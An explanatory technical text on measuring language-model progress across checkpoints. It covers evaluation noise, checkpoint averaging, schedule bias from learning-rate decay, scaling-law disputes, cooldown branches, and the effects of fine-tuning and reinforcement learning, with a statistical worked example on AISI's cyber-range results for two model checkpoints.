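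The ratios vary widely. For 1-billion-parameter models, the ratio was 9.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 1.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst of the 25 models was barely larger than the normal variation among one model's final checkpoints, so ranking two models from one checkpoint each would have been close to guessing. Models this small solve few GSM8K problems, so the ratio could be much higher for stronger ones. In general, the benchmarks that separate small models well are different from those that separate large ones.

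Better measurement can raise the ratio without more training. Scoring the model by the probability it gives to the correct answer, rather than just by whether it answers correctly, raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming problems. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which outsiders seldom have for closed models. Dropping poor questions can also help. A selection of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test, despite having fewer questions. Half of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

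### Averaging checkpoints to see the trend

If single checkpoints are noisy, combining several should give a clearer view of progress. To reduce checkpoint noise, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, averaged the weights of the last five checkpoints into one model used only for testing. They scored that model by pass@16 instead of by a single answer to reduce prediction noise. They tested this combination on models of 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using two mathematics and two programming benchmarks.

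Their measure of success was Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints in training and their scores:

τ = 4P/(n(n − 1)) − 1

Here n is the number of checkpoints and P is the number of pairs in which the later checkpoint scored higher. τ is 1 if every later checkpoint beats every earlier one, and about 0 if scores are unrelated to training order. The table gives the average over the four benchmarks.

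| Model size | One checkpoint, one answer | Five checkpoints averaged | pass@16 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 4 billion | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 8 billion | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

For the smallest model with pass@16 only, Wang and colleagues report an average of 0.562, but the four values in that row average 0.71. A τ of 0.64 means about 82% of checkpoint pairs were in the expected order, and 0.80 means about 90%. The improvement is consistent across the three sizes but less certain for any one benchmark. On the programming test HumanEval, the smallest model's τ rose from 0.13 to 0.49, but the 95% confidence intervals (−0.31 to 0.57 and 0.00 to 0.89) overlap heavily.

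In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues made 12 models of 243 million parameters that differed only in their learning-rate schedule over the last 10% of pretraining, then gave each the same supervised fine-tuning. When they scored one answer per problem, 50% of the 66 possible pairs changed order after fine-tuning, so the pretraining ranking predicted the final order no better than chance. With pass@16, 23% changed order. The 50% figure should not be applied to other comparisons, because these 12 models were nearly identical, which made their order unusually easy to change. The ranking after fine-tuning was also noisy, so some of the reversals probably have nothing to do with the pretraining scores.

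Judging the method by τ counts every drop in score as an error, which makes sense only if the model improves steadily. If a batch of bad data damages a model's coding ability for a while, the drop is real and a developer would want to see it, but it lowers τ, so any procedure that hides it will look better. When five checkpoints are averaged, the newest contributes only a fifth of the averaged weights, so a sudden regression would appear late and look smaller than it is. Successive averages also share four of their five checkpoints, which by itself smooths the curve. Anyone using the method should plot the raw scores beside the averaged ones and investigate drops that last for several saves.

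The averaged model also resembles an annealed copy of the model being trained, and Wang and colleagues found that it can outscore every checkpoint that went into it. Comparing an averaged copy of one model with a raw checkpoint of another would therefore reintroduce a stage effect. Heineman and colleagues avoided this by averaging the final checkpoints' scores instead of their weights. On the average of all 30 benchmarks, this raised the share of model pairs ranked correctly using small models from 68.9% to 71.3%. However, averaged scores lag behind a model that is improving quickly.

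Pass@16 is noisy for problems that the model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, at least one success in 16 is almost certain, so the result hardly varies. But if it solves a problem on 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 56%, so whether the problem counts as solved depends largely on luck. The share of successes among the same 16 attempts would be a steadier measure of the model's skill on such problems. Pass@k works badly on multiple-choice tests because repeated guessing finds the right option. On CMMLU, a Chinese knowledge test, τ fell from 0.91 with one answer to 0.30 with pass@4.

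### A worked example with ten attempts

Tests of dangerous capabilities often include few attempts, because each one can be long and expensive. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI took these results as evidence that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what the best models can do.

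Fisher's exact test suits such counts because it doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation. The test assumes that the checkpoints are equally good. On "The Last Ones", 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, and under that assumption every set of 9 attempts was equally likely to be the successful one. The newer checkpoint has 6 or more successes in 31,060 of the 167,960 possible sets, so the one-sided p-value is 0.18. The doubling of the success rate is therefore weak evidence on its own. With the earlier checkpoint at 3 of 10, the newer one would have needed 8 of 10 to bring the p-value below 0.05.

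The calculation for "Cooling Tower" requires an assumption because AISI says the earlier checkpoint could not complete it but doesn't say how many attempts it made. If it made 10, there are 1,140 ways to place 3 successes among the 20 total attempts. In 120 of them, the newer checkpoint has all 3 successes, so the probability is 0.11.

| Simulation | Earlier checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | One-sided p-value |
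|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.18 |
| "Cooling Tower" | 0 of 10 (number of attempts assumed) | 3 of 10 | 0.11 |
| Both | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.03 |

The combined figure, 0.034, is the probability that the newer checkpoint would get at least 9 of the 12 successes if chance alone determined how the 9 successes on one simulation and the 3 on the other were split between the two checkpoints. It keeps the simulations separate because one is harder than the other. Adding the counts across simulations and testing 3 of 20 against 9 of 20 gives 0.041.

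The combined result is suggestive, but small changes to the data or the test weaken it. If the earlier checkpoint tried "Cooling Tower" only 5 times, the combined p-value is 0.07. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that the later checkpoint was worse, also gives 0.07. Fisher's method for combining p-values gives 0.10, though its p-values tend to be too high with counts this small. Someone who expected the later checkpoint to be better before seeing the data has good reason to use the one-sided p-value, since more training usually helps. Even so, the counts support little more than the conclusion that the later checkpoint is probably better on these two simulations.

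These results give little information about how much better the newer checkpoint is. A rough 95% interval for the change on "The Last Ones" runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 72. On "Cooling Tower", the newer checkpoint's three successes prove that it can finish the attack, but ten failures by the earlier one would not prove that it could not. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails ten times in a row 35% of the time, and ten failures are compatible with a rate as high as about 26%.

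The test also accounts only for prediction noise, because it treats the attempts as draws from two fixed sets of weights on two fixed simulations. If AISI had received a checkpoint saved slightly earlier or later, or built two other simulations, the counts might have differed by more than the p-value allows for. More attempts on the same two simulations would not remove that uncertainty.

More attempts would still settle the narrower question of whether these two checkpoints differ. If each had made 30 attempts at "The Last Ones" with the same success rates, there would have been 9 completions against 18, and the one-sided p-value from that simulation alone would have been about 0.02. Recording how many of the 32 steps each attempt completed would also help, because the totals count an attempt that stops at step 30 and one that stops at step 5 equally as failures. The earlier checkpoint completed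 22 steps on average.

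## Comparing snapshots taken during pretraining

Repeating a test reduces random error but not systematic error, and checkpoints from the middle of pretraining have a systematic error. They usually score below a model of the same design that completed its training on the same number of tokens, because the learning rate was still high when the developer saved them. This stage effect is called the schedule bias.

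### Why a mid-run checkpoint scores low

Suppose a developer trains one copy of a model on 40 billion tokens and stops. A second copy trains on 160 billion tokens, and the developer saves a checkpoint after the first 40 billion. At 40 billion tokens, the first copy's learning rate has fallen almost to zero, while the second copy's is still close to its peak because three quarters of its run remains.

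A high learning rate keeps the weights jumping around a good setting, because each update is based on a small and therefore noisy sample of the data. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) describes this as overshooting and oscillation along "sharp" directions, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply.

A toy model with a single weight w makes the effect easier to see. Let the loss be ½hw², which is lowest at w = 0 and rises more steeply when h is larger, and let each measured gradient contain a random error with variance s². With learning rate η, each step changes the weight as follows:

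new w = w − η(hw + error)

The pull towards zero and the random pushes eventually balance. For small η, the loss then stays above its minimum by an average of about

excess loss = ηs²/4

In this formula, training longer at the same learning rate does not change the excess, while halving the rate halves it. A real network has billions of weights and is still learning while it oscillates, so the formula gives only the direction of the effect, not its size.

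Training with a low learning rate from the start would take too long to get near good parameter values, so developers start high and finish low. *Straight to Zero* (2025) compared schedules across model sizes and datasets and found that lowering the rate linearly to zero worked best for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. It attributes this to a long phase of training in which gradient noise is the main thing slowing progress.

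### Cosine schedules and short cooldowns

According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the most widely adopted schedule is the cosine. It raises the learning rate briefly at the start and then lowers it along a smooth curve until the run ends. If the curve ends at zero, then after a fraction x of the run

learning rate = peak × (1 + cos πx)/2

The main alternative is the constant rate with a final decay, or cooldown, described earlier. The table gives the learning rate as a share of its peak, ignoring the initial rise.

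| Share of the run completed | Cosine to zero | Constant rate, then a linear cooldown over the last 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 96% | 100% |
| 25% | 85% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 10% | 100% |
| 90% | 2% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate at any point depends on the planned length of the run. If one developer plans a run of 10 trillion tokens and another a run of 20 trillion, then at 10 trillion the first model is finished and the second is training at half its peak learning rate. *ZEMA* (2026), which tests a new training algorithm against an established one, ran both on a cosine schedule 3.2 billion tokens long. It warns that the results at 0.4 billion tokens, an eighth of the way through, are not what a run ending there would have produced. Comparing the two algorithms at that point is still fair, because both followed the same schedule.

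During a cosine run, the bias is large early on and shrinks as the learning rate falls, so a curve of scores against tokens reflects both learning from more data and the settling of the weights. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, warn against extrapolating such a curve past the end of the run. The improvement near the end comes from the falling learning rate, so extrapolating it overestimates the benefit of more data.

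A constant learning rate makes checkpoints saved before the cooldown easier to compare, because they all have the same rate. The finished model performs nearly as well as one trained with a cosine schedule. Hägele and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter model with each schedule and found that a cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched the best cosine schedule almost exactly at several training lengths. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the average benchmark score was 46.26 with a cosine ending at 10% of the peak rate, 46.20 with a linear cooldown and 46.23 with a curved one. A cosine ending at zero scored 45.88, so the final learning rate may matter too, though gaps this small could be noise.

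### The EvoLM experiment

The clearest measurement of how schedule bias affects test scores is in *EvoLM*, by Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025). They trained over 100 small models to study how each phase of training affects the later ones, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They pretrained the models from scratch on 10 to 320 billion tokens of educational web text, and each run completed its learning-rate schedule.

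Qi and colleagues then asked whether checkpoints from one long run could have replaced some of these separate runs. They compared two models, one trained in full on 20 billion tokens and the other on 40 billion, with two checkpoints saved at the same counts during a 160-billion-token run. All four received the same fine-tuning, one pass over 100,000 examples.

The general accuracy in the table is an average over multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The other scores were measured after fine-tuning, on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. "One answer" means that the model always chose the most probable next token.

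| Model | General accuracy | MATH Level 1, one answer | MATH Level 1, pass@16 | MATH Level 2, one answer | MATH Level 2, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, finished | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion tokens, mid-run | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion tokens, finished | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion tokens, mid-run | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

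On general accuracy, the bias is 0.36 points at 20 billion tokens and 0.32 at 40 billion. Doubling the data added about 3 points, so a finished run could have matched the mid-run checkpoint with roughly 8% fewer tokens. On Level 1 pass@16, the finished models lead by 6.4 and 8.6 points, so the mid-run checkpoints solved between a third and a half fewer problems. Judged by general accuracy alone, the checkpoints would have seemed nearly equivalent to the finished models.

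The bias also changes the apparent trend. General accuracy rises by about 3 points from 20 to 40 billion tokens in both series. On Level 1 pass@16, the finished models stay flat, at 17.85 and 17.96, while the mid-run checkpoints drop from 11.44 to 9.38. On Level 2, the finished models barely change, from 15.10 to 14.88, while the checkpoints drop further, from 12.64 to 8.72. An analyst who saw only the checkpoints would conclude that more pretraining made the model worse at mathematics. This would seem plausible, because Qi and colleagues found elsewhere in the suite that very long pretraining can lower some scores after fine-tuning.

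The gap between the finished model and the checkpoint is more secure than the apparent decline. MATH has 437 test problems at Level 1 and 894 at Level 2. At 20 billion tokens, the finished model solved 78 of the Level 1 problems in 16 tries and the checkpoint solved 50, a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations if sampling is the only source of noise. (The finished model's score of 17.96% does not correspond to a whole number of problems out of 437, so it may be a misprint, but 78 or 79 solved problems would give almost the same gap.) At 40 billion tokens, the gap is about 3.7 standard deviations. The decline is nine problems on Level 1, or one standard deviation, and 35 problems on Level 2, or about 2.7 standard deviations.

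The fine-tuning seed is another source of noise besides sampling, and four fine-tuned models are too few to estimate how much each score would change with a new seed. In the project described earlier that repeated its fine-tuning, the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error. The checkpoint is behind in all ten comparisons in the table, but those comparisons involve only three pretraining runs, and both checkpoints come from the same run.

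The scores are also very low. With one answer per problem, the four models solved between 6 and 13 of the 437 Level 1 problems, and pass@16 depends heavily on luck when a model rarely solves a problem. The general accuracies match those of the suite's 1-billion-parameter model, and no model in the suite has more than 4 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that schedule bias can be small on one test and large on another, but the figure of 6 or 8 points can't be assumed to apply to a large model.

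The runs differ in more than the learning rate. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to checkpoints being saved "before learning-rate decay and data repetition", but they did not test the two causes separately. They could have done so by annealing a copy of each checkpoint.

Results from larger models support the finding that lowering the learning rate raises scores more on some tasks than on others. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model family, reports that scores rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall after about 10 trillion tokens. The gains were especially large on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a collection of hard reasoning tasks that the model solves in written steps. Hägele and colleagues saw a similar rise as the learning rate fell, but only on some benchmarks. A plot of mid-run checkpoints that ends with the finished model can therefore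 show a sudden jump in ability that comes mostly from lowering the learning rate.

### An early scaling law and its correction

Schedule bias first attracted wide attention in a dispute about how to use a computing budget. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, data and training computation. Training computation is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that it was most efficient to train a very large model on a modest amount of data.

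Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that model size and the number of training tokens should grow equally as computation increases. Given ten times the computation, both should grow by a factor of about 3.2, whereas under the earlier law the model would be 5.5 times as large and trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained with the same computation.

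Hoffmann and colleagues gave schedule bias as part of their explanation. Kaplan and colleagues had trained every model on the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens and taken losses from earlier points in the runs. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that these losses were too high, which made training on fewer tokens look less effective than it is. The distortion would be worst for small budgets, where runs are short. The fit would therefore favour small models trained for longer at those budgets, and overestimate how fast the best model size grows with budget.

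Their experiments show that the bias is real. They trained models with cosine schedules 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times as long as the actual run, and performance dropped clearly once the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. In another analysis, they trained each model size with four schedule lengths and looked for the lowest loss at every level of computation. The lowest losses all came from the last 15% of a run, so a finished or nearly finished short run always beat a checkpoint from the middle of a longer one.

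Whether the bias explains the difference between the two laws is another matter. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the earlier law with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and then corrected its setup one step at a time. They tracked the exponent a in the relation

best model size ∝ computationᵃ

An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues' original fit gave 0.88, or 0.73 after they adjusted for batch size. The results below are for RefinedWeb, one of two datasets that Porian and colleagues used. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate.

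| Setup | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the earlier law | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the initial rise in the learning rate for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer settings for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

Matching the decay moved the exponent by 0.03 out of a total change of 0.34. The final setup has no decay at all and still reproduces the law of Hoffmann and colleagues. The size of each contribution might depend on the order of the corrections, but decay is clearly not essential to the result.

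The bias had little effect on which model size came out best because it raised the losses by similar amounts. At the budgets Porian and colleagues studied, the best run was never longer than 10 billion tokens, by which point a cosine schedule of 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Almost every point in the fit therefore lacked annealing to nearly the same degree. The bias still affected the losses themselves, and Porian and colleagues found that decay lowered them substantially, by more as computation grew.

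*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats the original explanation, attributing the earlier law's error to losses from early, unconverged training without mentioning the larger causes.

### When mid-run checkpoints are good enough

If an even bias can cancel out, mid-run checkpoints might be useful after all, and they are nearly free. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, tested this on published results for 485 models from more than 40 families. They set aside the largest model in each family, fitted a scaling law to the smaller ones and used it to predict the largest model's loss. The law has the form that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced:

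loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other five values come from the fit. Using checkpoints from the whole training run, apart from the earliest ones, gave better predictions than using only the end of each run. For two families, OPT and Pythia, excluding checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%.

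Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) reached a more cautious conclusion in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws. They refitted scaling laws to their own models and to those of Porian and colleagues, using final checkpoints only, all checkpoints, or all except those from the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training. Including mid-run checkpoints sometimes made the fits more stable, but they call the effect "unreliable" because it depended on other fitting choices.

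Choshen and colleagues measured how well a scaling law predicts the loss of a larger model. Li and colleagues checked whether the fitted law stayed stable and resembled the one from Hoffmann and colleagues, which is itself an estimate. A law can predict losses acceptably even if its recommended ratio of tokens to parameters shifts from one fit to the next.

Mid-run checkpoints help most when finished runs are scarce and the forecast can tolerate an error of several percent. Four or five final losses poorly constrain five unknown values, so extra points from each run make the fit more stable even if they are slightly too high. Choshen and colleagues treat about 4% as the best error a scaling law typically achieves, close to the variation between repeated training runs. In EvoLM, the bias in general accuracy was under 1% of the score. This bias is in accuracy, not loss, but a loss bias of similar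 relative size would be too small to notice within a 4% error.

Their test is also a weak check for schedule bias. They assumed that the schedule's effect was negligible and defined the target to include every checkpoint of the largest model from 30% of training onwards. Because the family was trained on cosine schedules, many of those checkpoints were themselves not yet annealed. A law fitted to un-annealed losses can predict other un-annealed losses well and still overestimate the finished model's loss.

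Comparing checkpoints becomes unreliable when the difference of interest is small, the runs were at different points in their schedules, or the skill being measured responds strongly to annealing. In EvoLM, the same bias barely affected general accuracy but removed 36% and 48% of the Level 1 pass@16 score. Comparing two model generations usually combines these problems, because the newer model often has a longer planned run and the analyst cares about difficult tasks.

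### Annealing a branch from each checkpoint

The remedy is to anneal a copy of the checkpoint, called a branch, while the original run continues. The branch has to start before the token count the analyst wants to study, because annealing uses tokens too. To estimate how a 40-billion-token model would perform with a 20% cooldown, the developer copies the checkpoint at 32 billion tokens and anneals it over the next 8 billion. Starting at 40 billion would produce a 48-billion-token model, and its extra training would bias a comparison with a finished 40-billion-token model in the opposite direction.

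For the shape of the decline, Hägele and colleagues recommend

learning rate = peak × (1 − √y)

where y is the fraction of the cooldown completed. The rate has already halved a quarter of the way through. This shape consistently gave a lower loss than a straight-line decline, and its advantage grew with the length of the run. Cooldowns longer than about 20% of training brought little further benefit. In a run of about 20 billion tokens, a cooldown of only 5% nearly matched a full cosine schedule, and they suggest that what matters in long runs is having enough steps in absolute terms.

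Hägele and colleagues tested whether branches from a single training run can replace separate runs. They trained models of 33 to 360 million parameters on 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter. For one set, they trained a new model from scratch on a cosine schedule for each length. For the other, they trained each model size once at a constant learning rate and branched three cooldowns from saved checkpoints. Each branched model reached almost the same final loss as its counterpart trained from scratch, and the branched set took about half the computation.

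They also estimated how much compute Hoffmann and colleagues could have saved with branches. If each model size has four run lengths, at 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter, separate runs use 70 tokens per parameter in total. A single run at a constant learning rate to 22.5, plus four cooldowns that each take up the last 10% of their run, uses 29.5, or 42% as many. This agrees with their estimate of 2.36 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.59 × 10²³.

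Branches take even less compute for a developer who is training the long model anyway. In a 160-billion-token run at a constant rate, branches ending at 20 and 40 billion tokens would add 12 billion tokens of training, or 7.5%, whereas the two separate runs in EvoLM added 60 billion.

A further experiment suggests why such a short stretch is enough. Hägele and colleagues measured the loss at points on the straight line between the weights from before and after a cooldown, and it fell smoothly the whole way. The cooldown therefore seems to move the weights into a nearby low point in the loss, which supports reading the branch's score as the checkpoint's own score without the noise. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters, and that run was short.

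Later projects have used branches at larger scale. The Japanese team branched its 8-billion-parameter model three times, with decays ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores rose quickly in each branch once the decay began, and the third branch became the final checkpoint of that phase of training. Because all three endpoints follow a decay, an analyst can compare them with one another, unlike a raw checkpoint and a finished model.

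*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used the method to compare eight training configurations. For each one, it resumed from the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text, annealed for about 20% more steps, and reported the lowest loss seen during the decay. Choosing the best checkpoint twice makes each result look slightly too good, just as reporting a developer's best-scoring checkpoint makes a model look better than it is. Because all eight configurations were handled the same way, this bias affects the comparison between them less than it affects the absolute losses.

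A branch isolates the effect of annealing only if nothing else changes. Developers often switch to better or more specialised data during the cooldown, and the branch's results then reflect the new data as well. For two models to be comparable, their cooldowns need to have the same relative length and end at the same fraction of the peak learning rate. If the test requires fine-tuning, as MATH did in EvoLM, each branch needs the same fine-tuning.

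#### Cheaper substitutes

Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints avoids the extra training that a cooldown requires. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging greatly improved the loss of checkpoints trained at a constant learning rate, but not to the level of a real cooldown. Averaging checkpoints from a long cosine run gave losses that largely matched those of shorter, finished cosine runs. This makes averaging attractive for existing models, most of which were not trained at a constant rate.

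*WSM* (2025) compared the two approaches over a much longer run, testing averages of four checkpoints from a 100-billion-token window against full 100-billion-token decays that started at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens. The five decays add 500 billion tokens of training, 5% of a 10-trillion-token run, while averaging adds none. The averages outperformed the annealed checkpoints, and *WSM* concludes that they can replace the decays for judging a model's strength during training.

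*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a model, narrows that claim. The model's developers reproduced the advantage on a smaller model when averages replaced decays of about 500 billion tokens, but averaging showed no improvement over decays of 1 and 1.5 trillion tokens. They still used averages to follow progress during pretraining, and chose one as the base model for post-training.

Another option is to predict the annealed loss without annealing the model. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* proposes a formula, fitted to a few training runs, that predicts the loss curve for any schedule. The formula could estimate how far a checkpoint's loss would fall during a cooldown. That estimate would not be enough to compare checkpoints on a particular skill, since two EvoLM models with almost the same general accuracy had very different MATH scores.

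All of these methods need access to the weights, and branching also needs the training data and hardware to continue the run. An outsider who has only the scores of a closed model's early checkpoint usually knows the direction of the bias but can't look up its size. In EvoLM, the bias ranged from 0.2 to 8.6 points on the same pairs of models, depending on the test.

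## Comparing snapshots taken during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

An analyst knows the direction of the error for checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, but there is no similar rule for post-training. A later post-training checkpoint can score higher than an earlier one, lower, or about the same, and two metrics for the same model can move in opposite directions.

### Reinforcement learning and the choice of metric

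The EvoLM project, which compared mid-run and finished pretraining checkpoints, also varied the amount of post-training. Qi and colleagues started with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens of general text and then 50 billion more, mostly mathematical. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 worked mathematics problems, then gave separate copies 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 epochs (passes through the training examples) of reinforcement learning on another 100,000 problems. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

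Accuracy with one answer per problem peaked at around 8 to 16 epochs and then stayed roughly level, on mathematics and on tests of code, logic, tables and common sense. Pass@16 fell sharply after 4 epochs, while the correct ratio kept rising. The correct ratio is the share of attempts that succeeded, counting only problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

An invented example shows how these results fit together. A model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, so it scores 10% with one answer and 81% (1 − 0.9¹⁶) on pass@16. After reinforcement learning, it solves 30 of the problems 90% of the time and the other 70 only 0.5% of the time. Its single-answer score rises to 27%, while its pass@16 falls to 35%.

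Qi and colleagues conclude that, past a certain point, reinforcement learning makes good answers more frequent without necessarily improving the model's underlying reasoning. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether the model has lost the ability to solve a problem or now solves it once in 200 tries. In the example, 1,000 attempts at each of the 70 neglected problems would still yield at least one correct answer for nearly all of them.

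A moderate amount of reinforcement learning raised every metric. The table gives mathematics scores (in percent) before and after reinforcement learning, which lasted eight epochs in most of the suite's experiments.

| Model | One answer | Most common of 16 answers | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 12.8 | 14.2 | 34.5 |
| Same model after reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 22.5 | 45.1 |
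| 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 22.0 | 26.4 | 47.6 |
| Same model after reinforcement learning | 27.8 | 34.8 | 58.4 |

A tester might receive two copies of the same model, one saved after 4 epochs and the other after 16. The later copy would score higher on single-answer accuracy but lower on pass@16, so the tester could report progress or decline depending on the metric. Single-answer accuracy is suitable for evaluating a chat product, where the user sees one reply. Pass@k is better for judging misuse, since an attacker can often try many times and keep whatever works.

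The benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on earlier training. When Qi and colleagues left out the mathematical text, reinforcement learning lowered pass@16 and the accuracy of the most common answer below their levels after fine-tuning. The gain from reinforcement learning grew as they added more of that text. The effect of a training stage measured on one model therefore can't simply be added to another model's score.

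### Supervised fine-tuning and untrained subjects

The result of comparing supervised fine-tuning checkpoints depends on the subject tested. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on the same 100,000 mathematics problems for 1 to 32 epochs. Mathematics scores rose until about 8 epochs and then levelled off, while scores on the other subjects peaked at 2 to 4 epochs and then declined. An 8-epoch checkpoint would therefore look better than a 2-epoch one in mathematics and possibly worse in the other subjects.

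When the number of examples increased instead of the number of epochs, mathematics scores again improved steadily, from 50,000 to 400,000 examples, while scores in other subjects fluctuated and sometimes fell. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues divided 100,000 examples between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Mathematics scores were best when about 70,000 or more went to fine-tuning, but scores in the other subjects were best with only 10,000, so two developers with the same number of examples could produce models with opposite strengths by dividing them differently.

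Reinforcement learning also added less after long fine-tuning. A comparison made before reinforcement learning can therefore overstate how much a heavily fine-tuned checkpoint will differ from a lightly fine-tuned one afterwards.

#### A collapse from overlong answers

When Qi and colleagues gave the model eight epochs of reinforcement learning on 350,000 or 400,000 problems, its scores fell drastically. This drop, one of the largest in the suite, had little to do with mathematical skill. In the final training steps, the model had started to write much longer answers, which often exceeded its context window (the maximum amount of text it can process at once, here 2,048 tokens) and were cut off before they were finished.

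A run of 32 epochs on 100,000 problems did not collapse, even though it involved the same 3.2 million attempts as 8 epochs on 400,000, so the amount of training alone would not have predicted the failure. Because answers in the failed run grew longer only near the end, a checkpoint saved somewhat earlier might have looked healthy. Testers can catch this problem by counting unfinished answers separately from wrong ones and recording the average answer length for each checkpoint.

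#### Separate runs and snapshots

Qi and colleagues used a separate run for each amount of training and tested only the final checkpoint of each, so snapshots from one long run might not give the same curves. Supervised fine-tuning used a cosine learning-rate schedule, so a snapshot from epoch 4 of a 32-epoch run would be taken while the rate was still high and would show the schedule bias seen in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the rate stayed constant after an initial rise, so a snapshot from epoch 4 would be much closer to a finished 4-epoch run, apart from a longer initial rise. An analyst who knows the post-training schedule can therefore judge whether a mid-run score needs correcting.

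### Catastrophic overtraining

The length of pretraining can also affect how well a checkpoint responds to fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an early open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to follow instructions. They chose the learning rate that worked best for each checkpoint and averaged three runs.

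Before fine-tuning, the OLMo-1B checkpoints improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on school science questions. Its scores had dropped to the level of a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining, and it appeared in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens.

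One explanation for why longer pretraining can lead to worse results after fine-tuning is that models become more sensitive to changes in their weights. A controlled experiment pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Up to a point, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighed the added damage, but beyond it the damage was greater. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A lower fine-tuning rate reduced the damage, though models sometimes learned the new task less well.

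Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,500 when the smaller model began to show it. If the threshold grew in proportion to model size, the larger model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens, but they did not test that assumption.

#### The learning-rate explanation

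The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the 3-trillion-token checkpoint differed from the earlier one in learning rate as well as data. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the falling rate is an important cause of the fragility.

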